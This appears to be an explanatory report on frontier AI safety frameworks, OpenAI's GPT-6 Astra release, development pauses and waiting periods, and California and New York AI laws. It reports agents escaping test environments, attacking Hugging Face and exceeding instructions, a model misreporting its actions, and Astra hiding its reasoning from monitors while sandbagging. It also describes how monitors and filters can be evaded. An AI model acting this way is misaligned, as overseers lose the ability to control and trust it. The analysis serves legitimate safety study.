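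Anthropic's record partly supports the critics. Version 2.0 downgraded the threshold for models that could survive and spread on their own. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard the same month the company first put it into effect. Version 3.0 removed the lower research threshold two weeks after Anthropic said it was getting hard to rule out. The timing of the last change looks worse than it was, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025.

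The usual reply is that early thresholds were guesses, which people should correct as they learn more. For example, the list for 2020 includes "some ability to act as an agent." That would cover a program that books train tickets, and pausing at that point would have kept researchers from learning much of what they now know about how agents go wrong. The list was also written with hindsight. Its author chose the conditions after models had met them, and nobody knows what people would have promised in 2020. The condition about containment, though, looks more justified after the attack on Hugging Face.

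It is fairer to judge a revision by what the company learned. Anthropic downgraded the threshold for autonomous survival because it concluded that the abilities it first described did not need ASL-3 safeguards. It excluded insiders because it thought weapons advice was more likely to leak through a trick that worked for many users than through a stolen model. Outsiders can debate whether these judgments about danger are right.

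Anthropic stopped promising security against states for different reasons. It had found that protecting a model was harder than it once thought and that its rivals might not wait, but it had not found that a stolen model would be less dangerous. The difficulty and the competition may be good reasons for a company to change its plans, but they don't reduce the danger.

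## Safeguards matched to each level of danger

A capability threshold lowers risk only if the company treats a model differently once the model crosses it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. At the High level, OpenAI must protect a model against theft during development and add safeguards against severe harm before release. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

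Companies mainly use six kinds of safeguard:

| Safeguard | Danger it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the weights | A thief runs the model without any restrictions | Misuse by customers, accidents inside the company |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Customers ask for help with weapons or attacks | Stolen copies, new tricks, harmless-looking requests that add up to an attack |
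| Vetting users | Anyone can get abilities that only defenders need | Stolen accounts, vetted users who turn out to be malicious |
| Monitoring | Misuse spread over many conversations, agents that exceed their instructions | Harm done before anyone reacts, behaviour that the model hides |
| Limits on internal use | Agents or employees cause harm from inside the company | Outside attackers, faults that appear only in wider use |
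| Withholding release | Misuse by the public | Theft, internal accidents, similar models from rivals |

### How filters, vetting and monitoring work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes filters that work in stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. It passes anything relevant to a slower model, which identifies the kind of harm a reply could do and blocks the reply if the risk is too high. In higher-risk settings, another classifier monitors the internal activity of the model writing the reply. If that activity suggests harmful output is coming, the user sees nothing more until a separate check is complete.

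These filters back up the model's own refusals. On a set of hacking requests designed to trick earlier models, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. A hypothetical filter that caught 95% of the requests the model failed to refuse would cut that to about 4%. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that gets past the model may also get past the filter, and one that works once may work again. Companies therefore also restrict or ban accounts that keep trying.

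Vetting lets a company restrict what the public can do with a model while still helping defenders. Under the standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a program showing that a security flaw could be exploited. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted security workers, it completed 92%. Anyone who steals such an account gets the same help, so individual users must turn on extra account security.

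OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's internal monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Monitoring runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action first, so an agent can do harm before the system stops it.

### ASL-3 in May 2025

Anthropic first used ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons. It called the step precautionary and provisional. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that came out the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

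The new filters targeted only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic paid outside researchers to find ways around them. The company protected the model's weights with more than 100 security measures, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that stored the weights. Weights are very large files, so a speed limit gives staff time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying a one-terabyte file takes more than 11 days.

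Anthropic had still not confirmed the danger nine months later, but a false alarm would have done little harm, because most customers never ask about weapons and Anthropic could still sell the model. If Anthropic had waited for a laboratory trial to prove the danger, anyone able to misuse the model would have faced weaker safeguards in the meantime. Acting early is much harder when the precaution is to stop selling or developing a model.

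### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a harder version of this choice in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that after a few days of internal tests, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It announced this the next day, tightened security and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, the first for an OpenAI model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

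The most important evidence for the rating came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. Experts at OpenAI told Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and use them to take control of the computer. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official version. In a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

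Astra also scored 100% on a test of attacks that use known flaws. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated because the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to use the flaw it was given, then succeeded with another it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A further test had 22 challenges modelled on software in OpenAI's own systems, including gateways that control access to the internet. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

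Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in 2025, and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, it was still planning a revision. That month, OpenAI halted only the work on Astra that did not meet its new controls. This is consistent with the framework if those controls counted as the missing standard, which was for OpenAI to decide.

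### How OpenAI justified the release

OpenAI argued that its safeguards had to block two routes to severe harm.

One was a malicious customer. Besides using refusals and filters, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for vetted defenders to follow. It also made the model refuse more requests from accounts that looked risky. Four outside companies searched for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own automated search found new ways to get the model to help with attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them.

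The other route was an attack by the model itself, as at Hugging Face. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to that attack and planted a tempting target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the target in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra, so that the system could pause or end a task if the agent seemed to exceed its instructions.

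An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviewed a confidential report on the safeguards and made a recommendation. The company's leadership then decided the safeguards were sufficient.

The safeguards could slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### Whether the Astra case supports staging

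Supporters of staged precautions can point out that OpenAI defined the danger level more than a year before Astra reached it, and acted before it was sure. In less than four weeks, it delayed a valuable product, rebuilt much of its security and diverted computing power to monitoring, without having to settle whether Astra would ever cause a catastrophe. The release also had benefits, because a model that finds flaws can help defenders fix them. OpenAI told the software's makers about the flaws Astra found during testing.

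Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, suggests that the slowdown may have been the first by a leading laboratory because of its own model's abilities. But she points out that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the three weeks before the company promised better containment.

Critics can also say that OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first suspecting that the model had reached Critical, the framework's top level. The framework has no level that rules out release regardless of safeguards. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards. Outsiders can read only a summary of the report behind that judgement.

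The safeguards against the model itself were also weaker than the planted-target result suggests. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and Astra controls what it writes there much better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra secretly trying to underperform.

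Astra hid its reasoning on that test because OpenAI told it to, and there is no sign that it deliberately underperforms on ordinary tests. When OpenAI ordered it to attack the planted target, monitors that also had access to its actions detected every attack. But a model that secretly underperforms takes no suspicious action for monitors to detect, and this behaviour would undermine a system of thresholds more than any other. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in these tests did not prove the model reliable in other settings.

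OpenAI's framework always allowed the release of a Critical model with sufficient safeguards, so releasing one did not break a promise. The case is good evidence that a threshold can change a company's behaviour within weeks, but weaker evidence that the changes were enough, particularly against theft. AISI's December tests, run with the safeguards off, suggest what capabilities a thief would get.

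### Two models that companies held back

By contrast, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due to appear in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and to do more complex work with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). OpenAI said the model fell slightly short on safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026). One tested whether it stayed within its authorised task, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

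GPT-6 Astra went ahead despite a Critical rating, but GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped because of poor behaviour. This makes some sense, because a company can put filters and user vetting around a capable model, but these do little about an agent that exceeds its instructions while doing legitimate work. An agent that misreports its actions is also harder to monitor.

The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned release for safety. How strict the standard was is less clear, because outsiders do not know how far short the model fell. A rule that each model must behave at least as well as the last would keep standards from falling, but would not show that the last one was safe. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for a better model.

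In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability. It gave access to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. They would have perhaps six or seven months before open models caught up. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at the time, so no written rule required the restriction.

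Anthropic withheld a model that was less capable at hacking than GPT-6 Astra, though no threshold required it to. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the company's own threshold had taken effect. A threshold can force a company to act, but it does not determine how strict the company will be. A company that restricts a model by choice may adopt stricter measures, but it can also lift them without breaking a promise.

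### Internal use before release

Developers usually add filters and user vetting to a model only after employees and automated agents have worked with it, and may never add them to a model they keep for themselves. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so stricter rules for public release would not have prevented it.

Tests before internal use can miss problems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model it trained to work on a problem for long periods. Employees used the model for mathematics and other tasks, and OpenAI credits it with work that led to the disproof of a well-known geometry conjecture. But the model's persistence also gave it more opportunities to do things its users did not want. OpenAI's tests had missed these failures, so the company paused access and wrote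 new tests. It then restored limited access, according to Tarre's *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (2026).

Limited internal use served here as a further test, revealing faults while few people were using the model. This is a good reason to allow internal use before a model is ready for release. But such testing is safe only if a failure does little damage, which becomes less likely as models get better at hacking.

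A company also has to train a model before it can test what the model can do. OpenAI's framework partly allows for this by calling for extra safeguards when the company forecasts that a model will become Critical. But with Astra, OpenAI announced the danger only after testing a model that staff were already using. Until the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI did not monitor all training and other use in which models had access to tools.

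OpenAI has since tightened its rules for this period. A model like Astra must pass alignment tests before employees can use it as a coding agent, and only a restricted group gets access at first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

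Detecting a problem may take much longer than stopping it. Under the procedure it described in August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a dangerous run could last about an hour even if both time limits were met, and longer if the monitors missed it. An hour is much less than the roughly five hours GPT-6.2 Astra needed for its fastest break-in on AISI's hardest network.

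OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further, arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities can bring problems that earlier evidence doesn't cover. The proposal would at least require companies to explain why a model is safe to train as well as to sell.

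### Open weights cannot be recalled

Staged precautions depend on developers being able to add safeguards later. OpenAI can update Astra's filters overnight when someone finds a way around them, ban an account, or withdraw the model. If a developer releases a model's weights, it can't apply any of these measures to copies that people have already downloaded.

Releasing a model's weights publicly makes an error in testing much harder to correct. Suppose a developer decides that a model is harmless, and six months later someone discovers that a new set of tools makes it good at designing attacks. The developer can raise its safeguards that day if customers use the model through its servers. But if the weights are public, an attacker will keep the old version even if the developer publishes a safer one.

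A developer therefore needs a larger safety buffer before an open release. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing weights can require a new assessment even for a model already on sale, and testers may need to retrain the model as an attacker would. A developer could also offer a model through its own servers for several months and release the weights only if no serious problem appears. This would catch some faults, but it can't account for every technique developed later, and ordinary customers may never try what a determined attacker would.

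An open model that is only slightly better at attacks than those already available may still be worth releasing, because open models also help defenders. The case for release is much weaker for the first open model to reach a dangerous level, because any safeguards found to be missing after release will have to come from outside the model, such as patched software, better network security and screening of DNA orders.

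## Slowing development as a precaution

If a company cannot get its safeguards ready in time, it can delay the model. By late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development, although they and their critics meant different things by it.

### Four ways to slow down

| Kind | What developers do | What it assumes about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Keep improving models, but more slowly, so that safety work can keep up | Present models are tolerable, but later ones will arrive before their safeguards unless progress slows |
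| Pause at a threshold | Stop when a model reaches a stated level, and resume once the safeguards are ready | Models below that level are safe enough, and people will notice when one reaches it |
| Immediate pause | Stop now, until alignment and security are much better | Present models are dangerous, or the next one might be and nobody can tell beforehand |
| Cap on capability | Agree on a level that no model may exceed until certain conditions hold | The danger lies above some level that people can measure, whatever present models are like |

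Someone can want an immediate pause without thinking that today's models could cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If that forecast is right and the safety work takes longer than a year, developers should pause now even if GPT-6.2 Astra is harmless. A pause in training does not affect models already on sale, so it is a poor remedy if the main worry is present systems.

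### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, which is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown.

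Amodei took up the phrase in September. Two things had convinced him. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Under pacing as Amodei defines it, companies go on training models, but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
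2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so governments would have to support it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side is complying.

The evaluators come first because a company has little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down unless somebody inside the rival company can check it. But Amodei does not insist on the order, and he expects some steps to be much harder than others.

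On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed this with an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which names five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the last, the government could block a model that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, which would write a pause at a threshold into law. The speed limit, also a form of pacing, has attracted the most analysis.

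### The waiting period

AI companies have used AI to improve AI for years, for example to write code that filters training data. Amodei accepts this, but thinks no company should let models build their own successors without human involvement, and he wants a clear line somewhere between the two. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to help improve future frontier models. The company could still use the model for other work, including safety research. A government agency could extend the waiting period substantially.

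He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each model must wait 60 days before helping to build the next, a chain of models can grow by at most six a year, however capable the models become. A 90-day wait allows four a year, and a 14-day wait allows 26.

Anthropic will itself experiment with the 14-day version for each of its models that advances the frontier. It is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

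If a waiting period applied only to big improvements, a company could avoid it by training a series of slightly better models. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a forum post, suggests closing this loophole by requiring a wait for any new model that is substantially more capable than the last model to complete one, so that small improvements would add up. The wait would begin when the developer sent an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. The developer could keep training the model during the wait, because a ban on further training would encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing. The auditor could also release one version early in an emergency, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

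The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks a company should release a model to the public before using it to build its successor. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument that the second step is riskier than the first, so a company that does not trust its safeguards enough to release a powerful model should not let it build its successor either. The argument works well for models that misbehave, since wide use exposes faults that internal tests miss. It works less well for a model that is good at designing pathogens, which might be dangerous to release but fairly safe to use on chip design inside a guarded building. Patel's rule would push companies to release such a model sooner than they should.

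### How much time a wait would buy

Amodei's waiting period would provide much less than the extra year or two he hopes for, according to a calculation by Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. They put the waits into a model of AI progress from AI Futures Project:

| Wait for each new model | Delay to superintelligence |
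|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 126 days |

The total delay is longer than one waiting period because several models must go through one before superintelligence arrives. It is still short because the company continues its research during each waiting period with the best model that has already completed its own, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a company's current model makes its research three times as fast as it would be without AI, and that a new model would make it four times as fast. In 60 days with the old model, the company does as much research as it could have done in 180 days without AI, when the new model would have given it 240. Once the wait is over, the new model makes up the missing 60 days' worth in 15 days. So:

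delay from one wait = length of the wait × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

Here that is 60 × (1 − 3/4) = 15 days. If eight models in a row each made research a third faster than the one before, the total delay would be 120 days. The formula only works if each wait ends before the next model is ready. If new models arrived every few weeks, researchers would be using a model several versions old, and each wait would delay them more.

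Lifland (2026), who works at AI Futures Project, gives similar estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months and the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about four weeks and the second by about two weeks. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they generously assume that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Their agreement with Gould and Bostock is weaker support than it looks, because the estimates come from the same group's modelling.

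In that modelling, AI improves quickly at the judgement that research requires. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI gets better much more slowly at telling whether a promising result has real value outside the experiment. With no waits, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029 in this variant, and restoring the faster rate of improvement moves the date to June 2027. That single assumption changes the date by 20 months, far more than any of the proposed waits.

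Lifland's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The company's research continues during the delay, so the training run will start later but with better methods.

Besides delaying development, a waiting period gives testers time to find faults before a model can pass them on to its successor. For this purpose, the length of the wait matters less than whether the faults show up during it. OpenAI's monitors might catch an escaped agent in minutes, but Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own incidents. Testing for two weeks, or even 90 days, would have missed a fault like that.

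### OpenAI's pause in September

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its latest models. Five days earlier, an agent had found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and used it to reach a public chatbot, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The model's training already penalised such escapes. Monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones. It abandoned the training run anyway and planned to start another with more alignment measures. The pause also covered tests and other internal work in which the latest models used tools, but customers could still use ChatGPT.

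OpenAI announced the pause in training hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Condon (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second halt in three months. The first followed the attack on Hugging Face, and in August Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety. In September OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

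This resembles a pause at a threshold, except that an incident, not a test score, triggered it. It suggests that OpenAI had learned from the spring, when work continued after some employees saw agents using unauthorised message boards. If developers pause only after an incident, nobody has to predict which ability will be dangerous, but something has to go wrong first. That is acceptable when the incident is an agent contacting a chatbot, but it would be a poor way to learn that a model can take over a power grid.

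OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. Its leaders later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", a claim outsiders cannot check. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale less than two months after the announcement, so any delay the pause caused to OpenAI's products was short.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a cap on AI capability in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They give human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they would rather never build superintelligence than lose that control. They propose that AI companies agree to "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI becomes, which can loosen as safety methods improve and people's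 own abilities grow. Companies should also have to demonstrate that their safeguards are sufficient before going beyond each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules need to be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

Such a cap needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text:

perplexity = *e*^(pretraining loss)

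A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. A lower number is better. The loss itself is also known as log-perplexity. OpenAI's figures, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists them, convert as follows:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
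| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

These differences are small for such large changes in ability, so a cap would have to be precise. It might also have to come soon. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the rate of the preceding years.

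Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks perplexity tracks something fundamental because most other techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity also gives companies a single number to compare, and they can measure it during pre-training, before a model has any tools. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing development, but thought it much better than computing power alone, because a company that finds better training methods can build a stronger model with the same chips.

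O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that perplexity depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into pieces, so two equally capable models can get different scores. Companies could largely fix this by using the same test text and measuring loss per character. They would then need someone to keep the text secret, because a model trained on it would score too well.

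O'Shei's other objection is harder to answer, because perplexity does not measure what an agent will do with access to a company's systems. It also leaves out what a model gains in post-training, which was much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. A company that reached a perplexity cap could stop pre-training, spend everything on reinforcement learning, and keep building more dangerous models without breaking the rule. Perplexity is therefore more useful for tracking how fast the field is moving than for deciding which models are safe.

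OpenAI's proposal partly allows for this, since Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It makes sense to begin there because companies would have to show at every later threshold that their safeguards worked, and much of their evidence would come from watching how models behave. If a model can hide what it is doing, that evidence is worth little. This threshold may not be far off, since a monitor reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning missed most of the cases in which the model deliberately underperformed, as OpenAI had instructed it to. A strict version of the threshold might already rule out some models on sale.

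The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if they did not. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far, because no company yet has to do anything differently. It is harsh on the idea, though, since a limit that rises only when companies prove their safeguards work could still hold them back for years.

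### The case for stopping

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but would make it longer. He thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block individual models at capability thresholds. Blocking a model means arguing about how dangerous it is, and he thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle such arguments.

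The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is blunter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the driver needs to stop. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude take AI beyond human control, waiting 14 days for each adds up to 84 days. His figure is more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37 days because he assumes, for the sake of argument, that nothing else progresses during the waits.

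Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. But if a company's rivals are three months behind, stopping alone might delay the disaster by only about three months. Häggström could reply that three months are worth having, and that nothing would alarm governments more than a leading AI company shutting down its research. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against stopping alone, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have criticised his argument.

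Amodei justifies staying in the race by arguing that a successful company can pull others towards better safety practices, partly because job candidates tell rivals why they chose Anthropic. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks these safety improvements do not make up for Anthropic speeding up the race to superintelligence, because even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate".

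### The case against slowing down

From the other side, critics have accused Anthropic of using its calls for regulation to seek regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Amodei acknowledged these accusations in September. They have some merit, because Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November and could pay for audits and risk assessments that might ruin a small rival. But the waiting period would mainly burden the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. Amodei also opposes any weakening of companies' legal liability for harm and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, the opposite of what a company looking for protection would normally request.

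Others fear that a pause would be impossible to undo. In a forum post, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI's rapid progress depends on heavy investment, which depends on momentum. Investors would leave during a pause and might not return, so AI would improve only as fast as computer chips do. Humanity might then never build superintelligence, an outcome wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Investors did not seem frightened by a short delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced one of six weeks. But the shares may have risen for other reasons, and investors might react differently to a pause of several years.

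It may also be possible to improve safety without slowing research much. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Shifting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a pessimistic case and from 25% to 14% in a milder one. The best rule that also cut capability research lowered the chance by no more than one further percentage point. However, the calculation sets a deadline for every new capability, so it cannot show what a long pause would achieve. The 51% chance that remains in the pessimistic case is also a strong reason to try other measures.

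### Competition with China

The most common objection to slowing down is that a rival will use the time to pull ahead. President Trump raised this objection in September, when he told reporters that the United States was leading China by a lot and would not be "putting on brakes".

Amodei accepts part of this but rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, for three reasons. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also argues that the benefits are large and urgent, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Finally, he believes that AI can be built safely, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

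By Amodei's own figures, competition leaves little room for delay. He puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a 60-day wait delays American companies by 126 days and Chinese ones not at all, it uses up between a third and two thirds of that lead. The 14-day wait uses up between a tenth and a fifth. Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, trails the best public models by only about three months, so the lead may be shorter than Amodei thinks. But companies that learn by copying the leader will slow down somewhat when the leader does. Amodei would also restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which could lengthen the lead and leave more time for caution.

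Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. If safety takes many years and the lead is at most one, the United States cannot get enough time by itself and needs an agreement with China. An American pause would show that the United States was serious about reaching an agreement. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers, which was a small opening but far from an agreement to slow down. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want American companies to resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

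## Laws and outside checks on staged precautions

OpenAI itself decided that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It also decided when training could resume after the September pause. Anthropic also decided for itself when it had met its own research threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold months earlier, but could only publish its disagreement. No American law written for AI gave anyone outside these companies the final say on these decisions.

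### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not specify which capabilities create that risk or which safeguards are enough, so each company sets its own thresholds in its framework.

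A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore fine a company for violating its current framework, but not for weakening that framework beforehand. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company the size of Anthropic.

SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies some power to verify it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence, because acting too early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed.

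Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident on the law's list involve actual injury or catastrophic harm. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause also requires the deception to show that catastrophic risk has materially increased, and the company first judges whether it does.

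New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the closest the bill came to a legal limit on danger. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban.

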